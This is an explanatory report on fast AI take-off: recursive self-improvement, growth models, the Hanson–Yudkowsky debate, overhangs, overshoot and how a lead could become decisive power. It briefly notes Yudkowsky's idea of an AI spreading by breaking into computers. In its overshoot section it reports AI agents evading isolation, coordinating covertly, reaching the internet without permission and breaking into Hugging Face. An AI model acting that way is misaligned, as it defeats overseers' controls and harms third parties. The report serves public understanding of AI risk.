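# Fast AI take-off: recursive improvement, overshoot and sudden shifts of power

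## What a fast take-off is and how it could shift power

An AI take-off is the transition from AI systems roughly as capable as human experts to systems far more capable. A fast (or hard) take-off lasts months or less, which is too short for governments, companies and other institutions to respond while it happens. The idea rests on a feedback loop. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI system that does it well can help build a better one sooner, and that system can then do the work better still. The mathematician I. J. Good published this argument in 1965, and people have disagreed since about whether the improvement would keep accelerating, how abruptly it would do so, and who would control the resulting systems.

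An early form of the loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They say the evidence for a runaway loop is preliminary but strong enough that governments should prepare.

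Scenarios of a fast take-off differ a good deal in detail, but they share a chain of claims:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. The better AI that results speeds up research again, so progress accelerates.
3. Capability overshoots: it passes the level its developers aimed at, or can manage, before they can react.
4. The developer in front pulls further ahead of its rivals.
5. That margin becomes power over the rivals before they can respond.

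Each of the five claims can fail even if the earlier ones hold, because they depend on different things. For example, showing in the laboratory that AI can do research wouldn't settle whether a lead becomes power, which depends on armies, markets and law. Small differences in confidence also compound. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 59%, while someone who gives each 70% should give them about 17%. Even if a later claim fails, faster AI progress can still do harm, since it could outpace safety work at every rival without giving any of them a lead.

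### From automated research to accelerating progress

Automation matters because a company can run many copies of software. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, the chips could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems, which do not yet exist, will cost no more to run than today's models.

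Even a workforce of that size could be held up by a few slow tasks. If people must do a tenth of the work, and the rest has to wait for it, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are. People still had such a role at Anthropic in late 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found human researchers in control there, with AI mostly assisting them.

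Sources differ on whether that arrangement counts as "recursive self-improvement". The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that builds its successor with no human intervention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies it whenever AI contributes to better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were in making iron, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. This report uses Ord's broad definition, so saying that recursive self-improvement has begun means only that AI is contributing to better AI.

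Automation by itself might only raise the pace of research once and leave it there. For progress to keep accelerating, each gain has to make the next proportional gain come sooner. A short equation, in use among economists and in most recent models of the loop, separates the cases:

dA/dt = kA^p

A stands for AI capability, or for the quality of the software. The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the initial pace, and the growth exponent p expresses how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. When A has doubled, the next doubling has twice as far to go, at 2^p times the speed. It therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

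| Exponent | First four doublings, in months | Time to a 16-fold gain | Time to a gain of about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15 years | 1,023 years |
| p = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years | 10 years |
| p = 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months | just under 24 months |

At p = 0, capability grows by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1, growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the proportional growth rate rises over time, though not necessarily as sharply as in the bottom row. With p = 1.4, close to the value that Chan and colleagues derive from past research data, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and the thousandfold gain takes nearly four years.

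The value of p depends on how research effort and the difficulty of further progress change as AI improves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of much of this debate, wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction. *Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's online reading guide to the book, explains that the top is "optimization power", the effort put into improving the system, and the bottom is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter by applying effort. Once AI does all the research, effort grows roughly in step with A. If recalcitrance stays constant, p = 1. If it rises in step with A, the two cancel and p = 0. For p to reach 2, recalcitrance must fall as the system improves.

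The acceleration can fail even if research is fully automated. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. Experiments need chips, and Chan and colleagues point out that if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips could stall the acceleration. Training runs can also last three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on most of these obstacles mixed or indirect, which seems right because nobody has yet observed a research field whose workforce grew a hundredfold within a few years.

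In the bottom row of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the equation reaches infinity on that date. Ord calls this singular growth, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. Like a physicist, he treats the infinity as a sign that the model must break down and something it leaves out must take over. One candidate is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from an AI system to the better system it helps to build. Ord proves that if the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per generation. Capability could still rise by many orders of magnitude before this limit takes effect, so the result should not reassure anyone worried about a fast take-off.

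The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, on which the programs have improved exponentially. The same history therefore gives p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the underlying one. Ord sees no agreement on which scale is the natural one for general intelligence.

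The phrase "intelligence explosion" is also used for different growth curves. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, written for a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, defines it as progress that approaches vertical over a large range. In some economic models, it means growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which is the meaning used here. If progress rose to ten times today's pace and stayed there, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. This would meet Chan and colleagues' definition, even though the curve would never be near vertical. A software intelligence explosion is the special case in which all of the acceleration comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays the same.

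### From a lead in AI to power over rivals

Developers plan their tests and safeguards around how much they expect the next model to improve. If the doublings shorten but the interval between releases stays the same, each release brings a bigger improvement, and Ord worries that society would then lose its chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. Overshoot can also happen without recursive improvement if there is an overhang, which is a stock of unused resources, such as chips, that one missing advance would put to use at once. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a first human-level system that has far more hardware available than it needs and scales well past the human level soon after it appears.

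Neither route is certain. Ord lists several things that might stop the improvement early, including the limits of current kinds of algorithm and a lack of training data in many fields. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society some warning. They also say that automated researchers could work on safety too.

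If AI capability advances much faster, the leader's margin over a rival grows even if the rival stays the same number of months behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times faster, that four-month lag would amount to forty months of progress at today's pace. But the lag may shrink. If stolen files, departing staff or published methods cut it to two weeks, tenfold progress would leave the leader only about five months ahead at today's pace. Progress could also speed up everywhere at once, with no project pulling away.

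The last step needs a standard for how large a lead is enough. Bostrom's standard is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. The standard is relative to the technology of the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. The standard is also demanding, since the power to dominate may be much harder to get than the power to destroy.

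There is no clear historical precedent. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that imported disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, replied years later that an AI could recruit local allies too. Another suggestion was the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945. A sceptic doubted that a handful of bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the losses of 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group inside the bomb project could easily have done so.

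In the same thread, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He observed that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it more likely that someone would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start stealing everyone else's. But he thought surprise could change this. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small part of what matters in the world to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%.

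Christiano was picturing a firm that outproduces the world, but a state has more direct ways to gain power. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike or threaten to strike first. They add that this might not work, because experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time and some new capabilities favour defenders. Weapons would also still have to be built, even if their designs were superhuman.

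### How fast, how continuous, and in how many hands

People often conflate three questions about take-off: how long it takes, whether it includes a sudden jump, and how many actors have comparable systems at the end.

Bostrom distinguished a slow take-off lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days. A slow take-off would leave time for new laws and treaties, but in one lasting days, only preparations already in place would help. On the forum LessWrong, a "hard" take-off takes minutes, days or months and a "soft" one takes years or decades. A six-month take-off is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's. It also counts as fast in this report, because few legislatures can complete major legislation in that time.

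Bostrom's fastest class of take-off has drawn the most criticism. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd because scientific and engineering projects do not run on timescales of hours or days. This objection is much stronger against an overnight take-off than against one that takes six months. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace objected more broadly that Bostrom's case for faster over slower take-offs was weak. She argued that hardware overhangs are one-off events and had probably been used up already, so his case had to rest on an enormous increase in effort, first from people and then from the AI itself. The exponent p concerns the AI's part of that increase. The human part has since happened, and according to a figure cited by Chan and colleagues, AI companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

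Answers about speed do not settle the other two questions. A take-off is continuous if it has no sudden jump and somewhat weaker systems come first, and a continuous take-off can still be quick. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets out four positions as its authors understood them when they wrote, with "intelligence explosion" in their near-vertical sense:

| Position | Intelligence explosion | Sudden jump around human level | Economic growth afterwards | Many comparable systems |
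|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, through full doublings of about a year | Yes |
| Robin Hanson, economist | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

Hanson's row differs most from the usual picture. He expects no explosion, jump or single winner, yet an economy that doubles within months would be far outside anything in the historical record. The table omits a combination that matters for power, in which progress is continuous but one project still gains a decisive advantage by turning a small lead into a large one. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* attributes this view to Kokotajlo. The page describes the combination as a little unstable, because a project with that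 much power could probably produce a sudden jump soon afterwards.

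## One machine improving itself: Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He gave the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument has five steps:

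1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

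Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, according to an extract from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Bookmate.

Step 1 is only a definition, and step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is plausible, because a machine that outdoes every human designer should be able to improve on a machine that human designers built. But step 4 doesn't follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none reaches 120. The gains might also stay the same size while each takes longer to find. Good's premises imply that ability feeds back into design, but they don't determine the growth exponent p.

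The definition in step 1 already puts the first machine far above any human, so it isn't enough for a defender of Good to reply that the ceiling may be very high and that machines could leave people far behind before returns diminish. The explosion concerns how much further the first machine's successors go and how quickly, which depends on the returns to each round of design. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes in the explosion, later treated those returns as the main quantitative question. He wrote a technical report about them in 2013, and the outline in his post *New report* begins with whether using intelligence to make more intelligence can keep producing returns.

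### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on the loop. Ord gives a simplified version. Computing speeds have doubled at a fairly regular pace for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose that AI takes over the research behind this trend and runs on the computers that it improves. When computing speed doubles, the researchers also work twice as fast, so they need half as long to produce the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time is:

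2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

With p = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The growth becomes absurd well before the end, since the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes.

The example makes the strong assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of research labour. Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the last, the faster researchers would only just keep up, and every doubling would take two years. If each needed four times as much as the last, the doublings would take two years, then four, then eight.

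The example also assumes that capital and factories can keep up. Chipmakers have had to spend increasing amounts to sustain Moore's law, and they need time to bring each new generation of chips into production, especially if it requires a new manufacturing method. By the tenth doubling, they would have to build the new chips and install them in the researchers' computers within a day and a half. Limits on manufacturing would probably stop the process before physical limits did.

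Solomonoff's own model was less tidy. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it halves in two. He then linked two quantities:

dc/dt = Rx

dx/dt = acx

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at initial prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant a, about 0.17, makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size.

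The model reaches infinity at any positive level of spending, R. It takes about four and a half years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21 years at R = 0.01. This result depends on the second equation, which assumes that a researcher adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar however advanced the technology already is. If progress gets harder as x rises, the model may never reach infinity.

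Solomonoff knew this was the weak point. The fall in costs had relied on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more such discoveries was "a faith based on performance of the past". He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

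### Yudkowsky's case for a local take-off

In Solomonoff's model, the whole field of computer science speeds up, and no single project needs to get ahead. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single project could get ahead, in a long exchange of blog posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky also expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". He thought it would take weeks or hours and leave one AI system able to produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

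*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario in his book *The Age of Em*. A small team with one AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then finds a big innovation in the system's software architecture. This was close to a real plan, as the institute where Yudkowsky worked was raising money in 2006 to build its own self-improving AI.

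Yudkowsky's main argument was about recursion. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared an investor who collects the same interest on a bond every year with one who uses the interest to buy more bonds. Human brains have stayed much the same while people built up science and technology, yet knowledge has grown roughly exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thought would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky thought this process would either peter out or run away. A gentle take-off would require diminishing returns exactly strong enough to hold progress to a speed that people can follow, which he thought unlikely.

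A reader called Phil objected that Yudkowsky had also said no mathematics could predict the trajectory, so Yudkowsky had no grounds for ruling out a take-off of six months. Yudkowsky answered that it is easier to estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth than to predict its path, and that the speeds people can follow are likewise a small part of all possible speeds. This would be a good answer if the speed of an AI's progress were drawn at random. But Phil also argued, and it seems right, that the AI starts out tied to human timescales, because people do the work of improving it until it is very capable, and it relies on the human economy for parts even after that.

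Yudkowsky used a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar gross brain anatomy, yet only humans built a civilisation. He said that this "lightly suggests" a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He cautioned that the two lines separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, and that how brains evolved might not apply to AI that people program.

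He also argued that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. He doubted that many ordinary minds could match one very large mind, since four chimpanzees together can't match one human. Solomonoff had made a similar point in an afterthought to his paper, preferring two experts in the same head to two in the same room.

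Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten important ideas, and possibly only one or two, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman system. He expected a jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. His test was whether it could rewrite the field's standard textbook, not merely its own code. AI now writes much of the code while people direct the research, which doesn't meet that test and so doesn't refute him. But it shows that partly automated self-improvement can continue at a human pace for some time.

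Self-improvement would put one project ahead of the world only if its rivals couldn't copy each improvement, and Yudkowsky argued that they couldn't. The AI systems of 2008 had such different designs that he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading what they had learned. Even two copies of one design would form their own concepts after seeing their first apple, and their thoughts would then be "written in a different language". An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built differently. The improvements, and any further gains built on them, would therefore stay with the project that made them.

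### Hanson's reply

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Conditions sometimes favour a burst of mutual improvement among a set of tools, he said, but such bursts usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

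The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

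Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have achieved much more even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team's AI should escape this problem. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, since his tools helped his staff but the staff still had to do the inventing. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

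Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor will finish ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when:

- quality depends on a few crucial choices;
- earlier wins make later ones easier;
- whoever gets to a resource first can keep it cheaply.

It tends to be small when:

- firms need inputs from one another;
- information leaks;
- competitors share standards;
- the law limits how much one of them can win.

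Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and added some of his own, so the two men disagreed about how strongly each item would apply to AI and which precedent to use.

The list helps to explain why earlier transitions turned out so differently. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth. When farming and industry arrived, the early adopters did well, but success was much less concentrated. Hanson thought this was because information leaked much more easily by then, partly because people shared more standards. He expected AI to follow the pattern of farming and industry, with AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy all speeding up together.

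Yudkowsky thought that farming set too low a standard and that the arrival of human brains was a better comparison. Hanson, however, attributed much of human power to language and the knowledge societies built up with it, so a clever newcomer without this inheritance would lose to people who had it. When it comes to copying, AI looks more like farming. A rival laboratory can copy a published method or hire the people who know it, whereas chimpanzees had no way to copy a human brain.

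### What each expected to see first

Hanson thought the first machine intelligence was slightly more likely to be a brain emulation, a detailed scan of a human brain running on a computer, than an AI that people had programmed. He also saw promise in Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts about the world into a database by hand. Yudkowsky expected programmed AI to come first and thought Cyc was close to worthless.

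The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared these and other expectations with the progress of AI since the debate. It put Hanson slightly ahead overall, though readers disputed several of the verdicts. The last column below draws on both the post and the replies.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | Programmed AI | Brain emulation, by a small margin | Favour Yudkowsky |
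| Is hand-entered knowledge useful? | No | Yes, Cyc is promising | Favour Yudkowsky |
| Do advances spread between systems? | Little, because designs differ | Yes, as designs converge | Mostly favour Hanson |
| How much computing power is needed? | Perhaps only a desktop computer of 2008 | A great deal | Favour Hanson |
| How many insights are needed? | About ten, or fewer | Many small ones | Disputed |
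| Does AI need human knowledge? | Good design can replace much of it | Yes, a great deal | Mostly favour Hanson |

The result on computing power is the strongest evidence against the idea that a small team in a basement could build a self-improving machine. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine learning runs doubled about every six months, and most of the gains depended on that growth. One reader replied that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's algorithms than with today's chips, which may be true, but nobody found those algorithms without the chips.

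Yudkowsky could cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI can advance quickly without human knowledge. In 2017 it taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson considered this weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could advance this way. Language models are much more general, and their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

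It is harder to judge who was right about how many insights AI would need. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which seems to fit Hanson's view. But both models use the transformer, a simple design that works across many tasks, and some readers attributed most of the remaining difference to more computing power and engineering.

Whether advances spread matters most for the single-project scenario. Most developers now use transformers, so an improvement to the design can help with language, speech and images at once. As readers pointed out, moving knowledge between two trained language models is still difficult unless they share a starting point, and developers often train new models from scratch. This supports Yudkowsky only slightly, because a rival can learn the leader's method and train its own model without merging the two.

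However, a leader could stop publishing, and would have the strongest reason to do so just as its AI began to speed up its research. Hanson's forecast depends on the leaks continuing through that period, and we can't tell from the record since 2008 whether they would.

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with a small team, but the leading AI projects are now among the best-funded in the world. His argument doesn't require a small team, though. In his 2013 report, he allowed that a large agency might build the first such AI on huge amounts of hardware, a case he found harder to analyse. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that slow progress on brain emulation has made Hanson's position less relevant, and that Paul Christiano has taken over the case for gradual change.

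## Overshoot: when capability arrives faster than anyone planned for

Yudkowsky expected a jump because he thought only a few insights separated the AI of 2008 from a superhuman system. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued more broadly that progress could happen faster than developers had planned for, for several reasons at once. Bostrom started from a formula in which the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort put in) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of further gains). People would supply most of the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI itself would supply most of it.

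An ordinary company is a long way from crossover, as an example in *Superintelligence 6* shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives hardly any sooner. Extra effort may not produce much more progress either. Katja Grace compared public funding for renewable energy research, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the field, and found surprisingly little relationship. This is only one field, though she picked it before she knew the result.

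*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, points out that Bostrom called his equations "intended for illustration only". One of his examples reaches infinity after 18 months, but he added that its assumption about recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

### Passing the human level

Nothing in the formula makes progress stop at human level. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, Bostrom imagined AI taking many years to match a mouse, many more to match a chimpanzee, and more again to match a "village idiot", then passing the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later. Bostrom compared progress to a train that "doesn't stop at humanville station". On this view, the gap between the least and most able people is small compared with the full range of possible ability.

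AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in past technologies, found no large jump in the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The programs beat the human world champion during that period and kept improving at much the same rate. Human-level play was not a barrier, but the programs took years to get from strong amateur play to the top level.

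One reason to expect AI to slow down near human level is that so much of its training material comes from people. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. In fields such as biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive experiments. AI might therefore quickly surpass people in some subjects and stay near their level for longer in others.

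### Spare hardware

The first route to overshoot is a hardware overhang. When AI becomes able to do a researcher's job, the chips to run a vast number of copies may already exist. Chan and colleagues' figure of about 20 million researchers (10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5 × 10^5 tokens per working day, with a range from 2 million to 200 million) gives a sense of the scale. The method comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which made its own estimate in October 2025. The result depends heavily on what counts as a day's work:

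| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per working day | Tokens generated per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 10 trillion | 20 million |
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 19 trillion | About 80 million |
| Software tasks done by GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 19 trillion | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined its two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also mentions an older method that divides the available computing power by a guess at what a human brain uses, which gives only about 100,000 workers.

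All the token-based figures describe workers at tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues' figure also assumes today's running costs, but expert-level systems may cost far more because harder problems can require a bigger model or a longer chain of reasoning. If an expert-level system cost 100 times as much, the estimated 20 million automated workers would fall to 200,000. The cost would have to be about 2,000 times as high for the automated workforce to fall to 10,000, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier companies' total staff.

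High running costs might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years. But the trend comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and may not carry over to research.

The workforce estimate is more robust than it looks, but a headcount is a poor measure of output. Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. The chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day in September 2025, and a company that moved all its chips to research would have to stop serving its customers. The chips count as an overhang only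 because one missing advance would suddenly give them a much more valuable use.

### Latent ability

A model can have abilities that its developers haven't yet found a way to use. Better training after the main run, or better tools around the model, may make those abilities usable without new chips.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives a small example of overshoot. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings, one that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and another that summarised old material when the record grew too long. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

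According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores leave out each provider's special settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good way to rank models, but a standard test may greatly underestimate the most a model can do with the best available tools, which is what anyone worried about overshoot needs to know.

Test scores can also mislead by rising at the expected rate while a model's practical abilities jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical future language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9% when its developers give it more computing power. That gain might be exactly on trend, so people watching the score would see nothing unusual. Yet if the less accurate model could plan only a day ahead and the more accurate one could plan a year ahead, the first might write news articles while the second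 ran companies.

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that it would build up an overhang. Chip factories would keep working and researchers would keep finding better methods, so the first model trained after the pause would benefit from all of that progress at once. If the resources available for training double every six months, and a developer normally releases a model every six months, the first model after a one-year pause would use four times the resources of the last one, with no model released in between.

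This argument is right about the size of the step, but the model after the pause would be no more capable than the one uninterrupted progress would have produced by the same date, and safety researchers would have had an extra year to prepare for it. The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped only large training runs, chips and methods would accumulate. If it also limited chip production and research on new methods, or if companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't train on them, the overhang would be much smaller.

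### Larger steps between releases

The third route needs no unused resources. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months. If AI research went ten times faster, each release would bring users and regulators what would take forty months at today's pace.

The company could keep its steps small by releasing a model about every 12 days, but it would then have only that long to test each model and fix any problems it found. With faster progress, the tests have to cover either a bigger change or the same change in less time.

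The steps could also grow in a way that is hard to notice at first. In Chan and colleagues' example of shrinking doublings (p = 1.4), the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months. With a release every four months, the successive gains would be:

| Release | Months from full automation | Gain over the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1.8-fold |
| Second | 8 | 2.2-fold |
| Third | 12 | 3.2-fold |
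| Fourth | 16 | 8.8-fold |

The equation reaches infinity at about 19 months, before the fifth release, so something would have to slow the process by then. Shortages of chips or data, which the calculation leaves out, could slow it much earlier. The calculation still illustrates the planning problem. The first two steps are nearly the same size, but a company that expected the fourth to resemble the second would be wrong by a factor of four.

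An incident in July 2026 shows how society can learn from weaker AI systems, a chance Ord fears it would lose in an overshoot. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI set about 1,200 of its AI agents to work on hacking tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators published a study of the agents' behaviour the following month. If the same tendencies had first appeared in a system several years more advanced, the break-in might have been much harder to detect or stop.

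A developer can test a model many times during training, so it would still see some of the intermediate systems, but the public would see fewer. Chan and colleagues expect companies to use their best research systems internally first, so a lot could change inside a company before outsiders knew. Ord suggests a monthly limit on capability gains as one possible restriction, and Chan and colleagues raise a similar idea.

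### Using up an overhang early

The main objection to the first two routes, which Grace raised against Bostrom, is that developers will probably have used up any overhang already. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI might quickly become much better by reading the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why it wouldn't have done so while it was still learning to read. The commenter was right about this example, because developers trained language models on a large share of the internet long before the models reached human level. Chan and colleagues now expect the supply of new internet text to fall short after 2028.

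Competition strengthens the objection, because rivals can take any easy gain that a company ignores. Paul Christiano argues similarly for a continuous take-off, on the grounds that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* accepts much of this, but in its model an overhang alone is not enough to cause a jump, because developers can use it up gradually as their systems improve. If something else causes a jump, an overhang makes it much larger. One possible cause is adding a missing part without which the rest hardly works. For instance, a project that was 99% of the way to emulating a human brain would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

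Research automation could have a missing part of this kind even if it advances smoothly. Research can speed up at most tenfold while people do a tenth of the work, but up to a hundredfold once they do only a hundredth. Most of the potential gain from 20 million automated researchers would therefore come when AI learns the last few tasks. A company could put its chips to work on research gradually, as the objection predicts, and still see progress accelerate sharply near the end, unless something else held it back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

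The objection doesn't apply to larger jumps in capability between releases, because faster progress would cause them even if every company's research sped up together.

### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

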